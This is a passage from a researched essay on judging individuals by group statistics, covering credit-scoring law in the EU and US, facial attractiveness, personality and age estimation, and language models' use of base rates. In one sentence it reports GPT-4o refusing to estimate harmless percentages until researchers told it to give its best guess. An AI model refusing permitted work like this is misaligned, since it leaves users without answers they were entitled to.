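The US Supreme Court took a stricter line on sex in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department required female employees to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. Nobody disputed the average, but the court held that the higher contributions violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employers from discriminating against any individual because of sex. The court reasoned that even a true generalisation about a class does not justify disadvantaging a member whom it does not fit. Many women die earlier than the average man, and those in the department's fund had taken home less pay without getting the longer retirement that was supposed to justify it.

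The department could not have known in advance which women those were. Equal contributions did not solve that problem, since they replaced the average lifespan of women with the average lifespan of all employees. A woman who was going to die at 66 still paid for a longer retirement than she would have. The ruling prohibited one reference class and left the department with a larger one, so in that sense it did not make anyone's contribution more individual.

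The department objected that men would now subsidise women's pensions. The justices replied that group insurance always involves subsidies. Healthy people help pay for the care of the sick, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married workers' spouses. Employers had accepted those subsidies without thinking them unfair, so a subsidy between the sexes did not justify making women pay more.

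*Manhart* therefore supports part of the Finnish ruling better than the tribunal's own reason does. No amount of evidence about defaults among men would have justified the gender points, because the objection is to using gender at all. The argument does not extend to every trait. Few legal systems protect place of residence, so an applicant who loses points for it has to argue that its link to default is weak or that the lender had better information to use.

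Swedish courts have dealt with the other part of the problem, whether a lender had enough information about the borrower. Mondaq's *The Administrative Court annuls the Swedish Financial Supervisory Authority's decision* describes a case in which the court sided with banks that the supervisor had criticised. The banks considered statistically relevant factors and had small loan losses, and the court took this as a sign that their credit assessments were adequate. But small losses show only that a bank's forecasts work for its borrowers as a whole. A borrower who repays by skipping meals adds nothing to the bank's losses, and neither does a reliable applicant whom it refused. In another case, an appeal court upheld a penalty against Resurs Bank, according to Lindahl's *The Administrative Court of Appeal upholds a decision on penalty fees*. The supervisor had decided that a credit report and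 a scoring model did not give the bank enough information about borrowers' finances.

### When a score counts as a decision

People who want to challenge a score first need to find out how it was produced. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented, but the person must still have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

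Credit agencies had a way around this. In the case from the first section, a lender refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023) but kept the inputs and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If that was right, SCHUFA owed her no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

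In December 2023 the CJEU closed the gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score in practice determined the outcome before anyone at the bank looked at the application. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful in such cases unless one of the exceptions applied.

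The ruling is realistic about how lenders use scores. SCHUFA could truthfully call 85.96% a probability about a group, but for OQ it had the effect of a refusal. The ruling is harder to apply, because, as Verfassungsblog points out, the same score may be a decision when one bank treats it as a cut-off and only information when another weighs it with other facts. An agency has to tell people about automated decisions in advance, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score.

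The judges did not object to predicting one person's behaviour from a group's. German law already barred lenders from using a score built only on address data, but they could use an address as one input among several if they notified the person.

### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU considered what a credit agency must explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal hard to understand.

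An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. If the agency had used one profile for the phone company and shown her another, it had to explain the difference. If it claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

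The judges suggested that an agency might tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Finnish applicant would then learn that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or spoken Swedish. That explanation is short and easy to understand, and it exposes the discrimination. A similar explanation would be less helpful to someone refused a loan for having a new job. From "You would have been accepted after two years with the same employer", the applicant would not learn that the rule comes from other people's defaults, or how many people with new jobs repaid. It could also easily sound like a criticism of the applicant's reliability.

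An explanation can also be accurate even when the forecast is wrong. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) cites work by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. This is unsurprising, because these methods show how a model reached its output, not whether the applicant would have repaid.

SCHUFA has since introduced a score that people can check themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, and SCHUFA advertises that individuals and companies see the same number for the first time. Age, gender, origin and name are not among the criteria, according to Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance publisher that relies on SCHUFA's own account. Companies are switching gradually, and SCHUFA expects about half of its corporate customers to use the new score by the end of 2026 (*Are all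 corporate customers already receiving the new score*). Someone refused by a company that has not switched may look up a number that played no part in the refusal, much as happened to CK.

Publishing the criteria for a credit score does not always stop people from taking a change in the formula as a judgement of them. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had fallen under the new system, whose criteria are published, from very good or excellent to good, acceptable or even sufficient, although their finances and payment habits had not changed. They took the change as a downgrade of their own creditworthiness. One man called it a massive deterioration that was neither transparent nor justified. The complaints do not show how common this reaction is.

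### Newer duties in Europe

The EU's revised consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), has applied since 20 November 2026. Lenders must base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, which is close to what the Finnish tribunal demanded. They may not use data from social networks. The directive also covers "buy now, pay later" credit, as Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) notes, so it applies to many small online purchases. If a lender uses automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of its logic and risks, give their own view, and have a person review the decision.

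Lenders in Finland must now tell people promptly when they reject an application, and generally must give the grounds in writing if the consumer asks. FIN-FSA's review suggests that some lenders will have trouble giving lawful grounds. Eight years after the Svea Ekonomi ruling, FIN-FSA found that some had not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law. It relied on the lenders' own answers, so the finding would be hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding.

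Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. Their developers must give lenders information about accuracy and known risks, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system, and tell applicants that they are using it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide one.

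### American refusal notices

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice, usually within 30 days. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender used a score from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it. That duty does not depend on whether the score counts as a decision, so American applicants avoid the problem that OQ faced.

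The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. It can write "length of employment" without saying whether the period was too short. One method the commentary allows for selecting reasons is to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified. "Length of employment" then means that the applicant got fewer points for it than those people did on average, though the notice presents it as a fact about the applicant alone.

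Regulation B also prohibits lenders from using sex in a scoring system, so the Finnish gender points would have been illegal in the United States too. It permits a statistically sound system to use age, if age does not count against applicants who are 62 or over. An 83-year-old refused credit would therefore have had a strong complaint in either place. But neither the American notices nor the European explanations have to include the group rate, so an applicant can learn their score and everything that lowered it without learning what share of people with the same score repaid.

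## Looks, personality and age estimated from a photograph

Credit agencies work from records of what people have earned, owed and paid, but other tools need only a photograph of a face to estimate how attractive, conscientious or old a person is. Developers train attractiveness tools to predict what a panel of raters would say, personality tools to predict how the person would answer a questionnaire, and age tools to predict the person's actual age, which is the only one of the three that someone can look up.

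### The average opinion of 60 young people

*SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of 5,500 photographs that researchers often use to train and compare attractiveness models. The photographs, most of them from the internet, show 4,000 Asian and 1,500 white people aged 15 to 60, facing the camera with a neutral expression. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27 rated the faces from 1 to 5. The team averaged each face's ratings and treated the result as the "ground-truth", the machine-learning term for the right answer.

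The score treated as correct therefore depends on the volunteers' opinions. They were Asian and on average under 22, and a panel of 60-year-olds in Brazil might have preferred other faces. A model trained on that panel's ratings could give the same photograph a different score without either model making a mistake. COMPAS scores similarly depend on the choice of norm group.

The volunteers also disagreed with each other. For most faces, the standard deviation of the ratings (roughly, a rater's typical distance from the average) was between 0.6 and 0.7 points. Suppose 34 of the 60 volunteers give a face a 3, 13 give it a 2 and 13 give it a 4. The average is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.66, but 26 people chose a different number from the average. The models' published errors and correlations imply that average scores differ from face to face by about 0.7 points, which is only slightly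 more than people differ about a single face.

The best model that Liang and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.90 with the panel's average rating and a typical error of 0.30 points. A typical panel member's own rating was about 0.65 points from that average, so the model came closer. This is a real achievement, but the model has only learned an average that leaves out the panel's disagreement. People can easily misread its score as more objective than any human judge's.

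If an app used this model to show someone the message "Your face scores 3.0 out of 5," the user could easily take the score for a measurement, like height. A more accurate message would be that a panel of young adults would probably rate this photograph at about 3, and that four in ten of them would pick another number. The app could show this because the collection includes the spread of ratings for each face as well as the average. The spread matters to anyone who cares about a particular person's opinion, because even a perfect forecast of the average would leave one rater's opinion uncertain by about 0.65 points.

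Liang and colleagues list make-up recommendations, photo retouching and cosmetic surgery among the possible uses. A surgeon who followed such a score would change a patient's face to suit the average taste of the panel.

### Personality from a selfie

Psychologists often describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues tried to predict these traits from photographs. They recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through advertisements on social networks and asked them to answer 75 questions about themselves and upload pictures of their faces. After removing careless answers and unsuitable images, they had 12,447 people and 31,367 photographs.

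One neural network turned each face into 128 numbers that stay much the same across different pictures of the same person. The researchers trained a second network on 90% of the volunteers to predict questionnaire scores from those numbers, then tested it on the other 505 men and 740 women. The correlations between predicted and self-reported traits ranged from 0.14 to 0.36 and averaged 0.243.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which here is about 6%. A correlation also gives the chance of ranking two people correctly. If both quantities follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one with the higher predicted score really has the higher trait score with probability

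$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For 0.243 this gives 58%, the figure that Kachur and colleagues report themselves. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score predicted from the photograph | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, women | 0.14 | 2% | 54% |
| Average of the Big Five | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
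| Conscientiousness, men | 0.36 | 13% | 62% |
| Panel's average rating of looks | 0.90 | 81% | 86% |

If a woman's photograph gives her a conscientiousness score higher than 84% of people's, and the correlation is 0.243, the best estimate is that she is more conscientious than about 60% of people. There is a 40% chance that she is less conscientious than average. The employer in Phelps's model makes the same correction toward the average when a test is unreliable.

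Without this correction, a tool can be less accurate than guessing the average for everyone. Kachur and colleagues report a typical error of 1.13 to 1.31 standard deviations for predictions scaled to vary as widely as the real scores. Guessing the average for everyone would give a typical error of exactly 1. With the correction, using the photographs reduces the error to about 0.97, so they contain some information, but they improve on guessing the average by only 3%.

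The researchers concede that photographs can hardly replace ordinary personality tests. They note that strangers who meet someone in person do no better, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.29, while relatives and colleagues reach 0.30 to 0.49. They suggest using the method where speed matters more than accuracy, for example to choose which products to show a customer. That seems reasonable, since a shop makes many such guesses and a wrong one does the customer almost no harm, but using the method for a job application is harder to defend.

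### What the network may have picked up

Kachur and colleagues say their result confirms that personality is related to facial appearance, and they list genes and hormones among the possible reasons. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* objects that they treat accurate prediction as evidence that the structure of the face contains information about personality. A network can predict a trait from anything in the picture that correlates with it.

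As precautions, the researchers asked for neutral expressions and no make-up, converted the images to greyscale and cropped them around the face. They accept that make-up, camera angle, slight expressions and the choice of picture could still have influenced the predictions, and that they cannot separate these influences from that of face shape. The network may also have relied on age. The volunteers were between 18 and 60, so if it could roughly estimate their ages, it could exploit any difference in how younger and older people answered the questions.

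Their results show some sign of this problem. Conscientiousness and neuroticism had a correlation of −0.51 in the women's questionnaires but −0.77 in the predictions, and other pairs of traits showed the same pattern. This would be expected if the network used a few general cues to predict several traits at once. The researchers mention consistent differences in picture quality as a possible explanation, alongside a biological one.

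Different photographs of the same person got similar scores, and 79% to 88% of the variation in scores was between people, so the network was not responding mainly to chance features of a single picture. It could still have been responding to grooming or equipment, because people tend to keep the same hairstyle, phone and favourite angle.

Most of the volunteers were white, which limits how much ethnicity can explain. In a more mixed population, a model could learn that one ethnic group scores higher on a trait and then raise the score of everyone who looks like a member of that group. An employer who used those scores as a personality test would be practising statistical discrimination, perhaps without knowing it.

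### The careers of 96,000 graduates

In a much larger study, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software to estimate the Big Five personality traits from photographs of 96,000 people with MBA degrees, and matched the results to career data from LinkedIn. The estimates, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predicted the rank of the graduates' business school, their pay and seniority, the industry they chose, and how they changed jobs and advanced.

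In the 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues describe the predictive power as comparable to that of race, attractiveness or educational background. The photographs were only weakly related to test scores, so they were not simply a substitute for measures of academic ability.

In a sample of 96,000 people, even a tiny relation is easy to distinguish from chance. A correlation of 0.01 would be about three times its standard error, but ranking two randomly chosen people by their scores would give the right order only 50.3% of the time. Statistical significance therefore shows that a relation exists, but it gives almost no information about whether the relation is strong enough to judge one applicant.

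Even a stronger relation helps the employer far more than it helps the applicants. Suppose a company scores photographs of 10,000 applicants for conscientiousness and interviews the top 1,000. If the correlation is 0.243, as in the Russian study, about 670 of those interviewed will be more conscientious than the average applicant, compared with 500 if the company had chosen at random. But about 330 of those interviewed will be below average, and the company will have rejected about 4,330 above-average applicants, who would not know that their photograph was the reason.

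The link to careers also need not come from personality. If recruiters already prefer certain faces, people with those faces will earn more, and software that scores faces will predict their pay. An employer who used the score would then be copying the preferences of earlier employers. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the researchers considered both biological and social explanations, including that other people's reactions to a face can reinforce a trait. Predictive power is not enough to justify using the score, because race predicts careers too, and American employers are not legally allowed to use it to choose between applicants.

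The researchers have become more cautious about using the measure in hiring. An early abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in 2025, called it suitable for wide adoption in research and hiring, partly because it might be harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, but also warned of ethical concerns. The 2026 abstract no longer recommends the measure for hiring, and warns that its growing use in screening raises concerns about statistical discrimination and individual autonomy. Gizmodo criticised the work as "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

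The software's claimed resistance to manipulation is itself a problem if the software relies on facial bone structure, because applicants can do nothing to improve their scores. If it relies on grooming and picture quality, they can improve their scores with a haircut and a better photographer, and the software loses its advantage over a questionnaire.

### An estimate with a right answer

Age estimates are easier to check than judgements of looks or personality, because developers can compare each one with a date of birth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit, using about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, which they have updated regularly.

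The best algorithm's average error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives NIST's figure as 3.08 years. Errors are often smaller for young adults. In the August 2025 update, the lowest errors for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.9 years on arrest photographs to 2.6 on visa photographs. The worst algorithm had an error of 10.5 years on the visa photographs.

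Accuracy also depends on who is in the picture. In a 2025 presentation called *FATE*, Hanaoka gave average errors of 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe and 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Errors were generally larger for women than for men. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because it has no direct record of ethnicity. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that both average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 update. No algorithm is best for every purpose, because the rankings change with the age range, the population, the image resolution and the threshold (Singal, 2026).

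An average error of two or three years is itself a group figure. NIST also tested the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. The first six algorithms all overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and rarely underestimated it. Estimates for photographs taken a day apart usually differed by one to three years. Averaging the estimates from more photographs would reduce this daily variation but not the five-year error, because something about his appearance consistently raises the estimates. A person who looks old or young for their age will tend to get the same kind of error every time.

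### The margin above the legal age

Shops and websites can allow for such errors by setting the threshold well above the legal age. Under a "Challenge 25" rule for a product with a legal age of 18, the software accepts anyone it estimates to be 25 or older. Everyone else has to prove their age in another way, usually with an identity document. Shops and websites then use the estimate only to decide who needs a closer check, and they settle doubtful cases with a fact about the individual.

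The table uses NIST's August 2025 results for photographs taken in immigration offices. The figures for 17-year-olds are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth. The adult figures give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. The last row shows the results a perfect estimator would get.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds accepted, threshold 25 | 17-year-olds accepted, threshold 28 | Adults sent for another check, threshold 25 | Adults sent for another check, threshold 28 |
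|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula (000) | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti (003) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Viante.AI (000) | 37.3% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| Perfect estimator | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 18.5% |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 keeps out most of the 17-year-olds who would otherwise get through, but it also sends more adults for another check. Most of those extra checks result from the margin between 18 and the threshold, not from estimation errors. If half of a website's adult visitors are under 25, even a perfect estimator with a threshold of 25 would send that half for another check. Viante.AI's algorithm sends fewer adults only because it tends to overestimate age, which is also why it accepts so many 17-year-olds.

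The margin protects some groups better than others. With a threshold of 25, Yoti's algorithm accepted 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia and 11% of those born in East Africa, but about 1% to 2% of boys from the same regions. Among 17-year-olds born in Eastern Europe, it accepted 5% of girls and 0.6% of boys.

An adult whom the software takes for a child can use the document check as an appeal. This is quick for someone who has a passport with them, but it requires them to hand over personal data that the face scan was supposed to make unnecessary. CaraComp's *Age Verification Failures* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-recognition software, describes this as the usual remedy for adults in Australia, where a dispute over failed age checks is heading to court. People without documents can't use it, even if their estimate is wrong by many years.

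### Asylum seekers without papers

The British government plans to use facial age estimation on people who arrive and say they are children, often without documents. The Home Office, which runs the asylum system, published a guide to this use in May 2026. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) reports that testing was to run through 2026, with use at the border planned for 2027.

Under the current policy, officials must treat the person as a child unless two officers independently conclude that their appearance and behaviour very strongly suggest someone significantly over 18. No social worker takes part in this first decision, and the person cannot appeal, though they can ask a court to review whether it was lawful. Anyone the officers judge to be an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at the asylum interview.

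An estimate that is too high does much more harm here than in a shop, because it could put a 16-year-old asylum seeker in a detention centre with adults rather than let a 17-year-old buy alcohol. The photographs may also be worse. In NIST's tests, webcam pictures taken at borders often produced larger errors than office photographs, because people turned their heads and the contrast was lower. According to Jha, the investigative organisation Lighthouse Reports analysed a leaked Home Office evaluation and found that the system classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when the images were of the lower quality typical at borders. Collings (2026) reports in *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation at the Border* that more than 60 organisations wrote to the responsible minister in June 2026 to object to the plan.

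The Home Office describes the tool as assistive because officers would still make the decision. Jha argues that this description keeps the tool outside most of the rules for high-risk AI, even though the first decision determines how the asylum system treats the person from then on. SCHUFA used the same defence when it said that it only supplied information to banks, and the defence has the same weakness here if officers nearly always follow the tool's estimate.

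Officers already make serious mistakes without software. An official inspection looked at 100 first decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later reassessed 29 of the people the Home Office had treated as adults and found that 22 were children. Those 29 were probably not typical, because doubtful cases are more likely to reach a local authority. Even so, these mistakes show that the useful comparison is between officers who see an estimate and officers who do not. The leaked figure describes only the software.

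## Language models and the doctor-or-nurse problem

A credit score or an age estimate addresses one fixed question, while the language models behind chatbots can produce an estimate about almost anyone from a few lines of text. They learn from enormous amounts of writing, which contains both stereotypes and base rates, such as the share of doctors who are men. Whether a model uses either to judge a particular person depends heavily on how the user words the question. Researchers have tested this with problems that psychologists first gave to people.

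### Engineers and lawyers

In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. Some participants read that the descriptions came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others read that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. This made almost no difference to their answers. They seemed to judge how much each man resembled an engineer and to ignore how many engineers were in the group. The problem became a classic example of base-rate neglect.

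By Bayes' rule, the answers should have differed a lot. A description is equally good evidence in both groups, so raising the number of engineers from 30 to 70 multiplies the odds that the man is an engineer by about 5.4, whatever the description.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the problem with 2,058 Americans, who did respond to the base rate, both the first time and when asked again a few weeks later. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer as each participant would, based on that person's other survey answers. These simulated participants responded to the base rate too.

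Psychologists disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) notes that demonstrations of it usually involve low base rates, and that people sometimes make the opposite mistake of relying too much on the base rate.

### A man and a woman who both performed surgery

Base rates about men and women are more sensitive than base rates about engineers. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. Of the participants, 93% answered "equally likely". They then read that "Person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated that statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The average rating was 2.3, below the neutral 4. In another experiment,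 people could share 30 cents with Person X. They gave an average of 4 cents if Person X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 10 cents if Person X had said the two were equally likely.

Cao and colleagues argue that Person X was statistically right. About two-thirds of American doctors are men, and some nurses perform minor surgery, such as removing skin cancers, so performing surgery doesn't prove that someone is a doctor. Suppose 60% of doctors and 10% of nurses perform surgery. Suppose also that, before we learn that the man and the woman each performed surgery, he has a 70% chance of being a doctor and she has a 30% chance. Learning this multiplies the odds by six, which raises the chances to 93% for the man and 72% for the woman. But if no nurses perform surgery, both are certain to be doctors and the base rate no longer matters. The same researchers had earlier studied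 people who use a base rate where it is irrelevant, in *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion* (2017).

Another 294 people gave their own estimates. They imagined a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and on average gave the man about a 70% chance of being the doctor. They then learned that one of the two had performed surgery. If it was the man, they gave him an 86% chance of being the doctor, but if it was the woman, they gave her only 78%. Applying Bayes' rule to each person's own figures gave averages of 88% for the man and 72% for the woman.

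In a final experiment, 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated how likely a man or woman who had spoken to air traffic control was to be a pilot rather than a flight attendant, and gave 90% for the man and 68% for the woman. Then 79% of them said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and their average rating of Person X was 3.3. Even the people who gave Person X the lowest possible ratings had judged the man about ten percentage points more likely than the woman to be a pilot.

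The comparison with Bayes' rule shows only that participants' estimates were consistent with one another, although Cao and colleagues credit the participants with "statistical savvy". The starting estimate of 70% was probably too low. It is close to the share of doctors who are men, but the other person in the hospital question is a nurse, and most nurses are women. If two-thirds of doctors are men and seven in eight nurses are women, which is roughly right for the United States, the odds are 14 to 1 that the man is the doctor, or about 93%.

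### GPT-4o and Claude answer the same questions

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these tasks, running the hospital question 420 times with each model. In each conversation, the model estimated who was the doctor (the "prior"), was told that the man or the woman had performed surgery, and then estimated again. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either at the start or at the end.

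The table compares the models with Cao and colleagues' participants. The priors are medians and the updated estimates are averages.

| Who answered | Prior that the man is the doctor | Answers putting nurses who perform surgery at 0% | Man performed surgery: chance he is the doctor | Woman performed surgery: chance she is the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70–72% | 35% | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 96% | 95% |
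| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 67% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Without being given a base rate, both models initially favoured the man as the doctor about as much as people did. After the evidence, the difference between the man and the woman almost disappeared. In nearly every conversation, the models estimated that exactly zero nurses perform surgery, so whoever performed the surgery had to be the doctor.

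The models' updated estimates did not always match the ones their own figures implied. GPT-4o's figures implied 100% in nearly every conversation, but it gave 100% in only 6% of them and more typically gave 95%. The order of the questions also affected the estimates. Claude's updated estimate was 100% all 210 times when it first estimated the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, but the median was 95% when that question came last. When the question came first, GPT-4o refused to estimate the percentages until the researchers told it to make its best guess.

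Vitali and Banaji then ran the combined experiment 840 times with each model. Each time, the model answered the pilot question, then unrelated trivia, then the question about the man and woman who had both performed surgery, and finally rated Person X. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four scales and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were between 3 and 4. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness every time.

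GPT-4o differed from people in this experiment partly because people were more lenient than usual. In a test without the pilot question, GPT-4o's ratings of Person X were about as low as people's. People who had just worked through the pilot question rated Person X about a point higher than those who had not, but GPT-4o's ratings stayed about the same. Claude's ratings were lower than people's in both tests.

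### Whether "hypocrisy" is the right word

Vitali and Banaji call this pattern "Bayesian hypocrisy", because the models used a base rate about gender and then gave Person X low ratings for doing the same. But the evidence differs between the two tasks. In the hospital question, one person has performed surgery, and if that person is a doctor, the other is a nurse. In the Person X question, both people have performed surgery and both could be doctors.

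If no nurse performs surgery, as the models' answers implied, both people in the Person X question are certainly doctors. Person X is then wrong to call the man more likely to be a doctor, and a low rating for accuracy is consistent with the models' own figures. The pilot question has the same problem. In 99% of GPT-4o's conversations and 96% of Claude's, the model's figures implied that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control, so most of the updated estimates were 95% or higher, whether the person was a man or a woman. The models clearly favoured the man before seeing any evidence about the individuals, whereas Person X favoured him after learning that both had performed surgery.

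In reply to a related objection, Vitali and Banaji argue that the low ratings, whatever their cause, contradict the model's earlier output that a man is more likely to be a doctor. This reply is unconvincing because a model can, without contradicting itself, give the man a higher chance at the start and then treat the man and woman as equally certain to be doctors once both have performed surgery.

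The charge of hypocrisy fits people better, since their updated estimates did favour the man. In people's defence, Cao and colleagues suggest that someone who makes Person X's statement could be a sexist or a statistician, and that if sexists are more common, a low opinion of Person X may be a sensible use of a base rate. On this account, people judged Person X by what others who say such things are usually like, which is the kind of reasoning they objected to.

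A less famous part of the study gives better evidence that a model can be inconsistent. Vitali and Banaji asked about a man and a woman who had each put out a fire. Claude agreed in 61% of these conversations that the man was more likely to be a firefighter, but its average rating of Person X for saying so was 2.4 across all of them. Even if Claude gave Person X the lowest possible rating whenever it didn't agree, its ratings when it did agree can't have averaged more than about 3.3, which is below neutral. Claude could hardly have treated putting out a fire as proof of being a firefighter, because then it would have called the man and the woman equally likely.

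The models' use of base rates also changed from job to job for no obvious reason. The share of people who thought the man more likely was similar for butchers, firefighters and construction workers, at 36% to 42%. Claude's share was 61% for firefighters, 1% for construction workers and 0% for butchers. GPT-4o's was 44% for construction workers, 4% for butchers and 0% for firefighters.

### A stated rate and a stereotypical description

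None of these questions gave the models a base rate. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, included one in a version of the engineer problem. They described a group of 100 successful professors, either 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities or the reverse. They then described one of the professors, Jason, and asked for the probability that he was a computer scientist. Raising the number of computer scientists from 25 to 75 should multiply the odds by nine, whatever the description of Jason.

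The table shows how the estimates changed. The figures for people come from Kahneman and Tversky's study and later repetitions of it, which compared a group containing 30 engineers out of 100 with one containing 70. People's estimated odds that someone was an engineer should therefore have been 5.4 times as high for the second group.

| Who answered | Uninformative description: low rate, high rate | Stereotypical description: low rate, high rate | Rise in odds with the stereotypical description |
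|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25%, 75% | 74%, 78% | 1.25 times |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25%, 75% | 65%, 76% | 1.7 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27%, 71% | 76%, 89% | 2.6 times |
| People | 43%, 63% | 67%, 81% | 2.0 times |

When the description was uninformative, GPT-4o and Claude gave the stated rate, which is correct and better than people did. When Jason sounded like a typical computer scientist, the stated rate had almost no effect. GPT-4o gave 74% with 25 computer scientists and 78% with 75. If the first answer was reasonable, the second should have been 96%. When Jason sounded like a humanities professor, GPT-4o gave 24% in both cases.

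Changing a word or two in the prompt could correct this. The model worked through Bayes' rule step by step when asked to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, or when asked for the "posterior probability" (the statistical term for an updated estimate).

Explicit instructions worked less well when the prompt did not state the rates. Li and Rui described a student called Adam, who resembled someone studying agricultural and veterinary science, and asked how likely he was to be in that field, in business or in computer science. The models gave the highest probability to the field he resembled most, even though it was by far the smallest. When asked separately how common the field was, GPT-4o gave figures of 2% to 4%, but it used figures between 10% and 30% when estimating Adam's chances. The researchers rewrote the prompt four times, putting more emphasis on Bayes' rule each time.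 GPT-4o did the calculation only with the last version, and it still used the wrong rates.

Li and Rui suggest that the cause is how developers train models on human preferences. This training compares an answer people preferred with one they rejected, so the model learns what distinguishes the two but not how common each kind of case is. Models also learn from many worked probability exercises, and may apply Bayes' rule mainly when a question looks like one of these. Li and Rui did not test either idea, but the second fits the effect of the word "compute". It might also explain why the models came close to Bayes' rule on the hospital question, which asks for each part of the calculation in turn.

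### Tests that reward opposite answers

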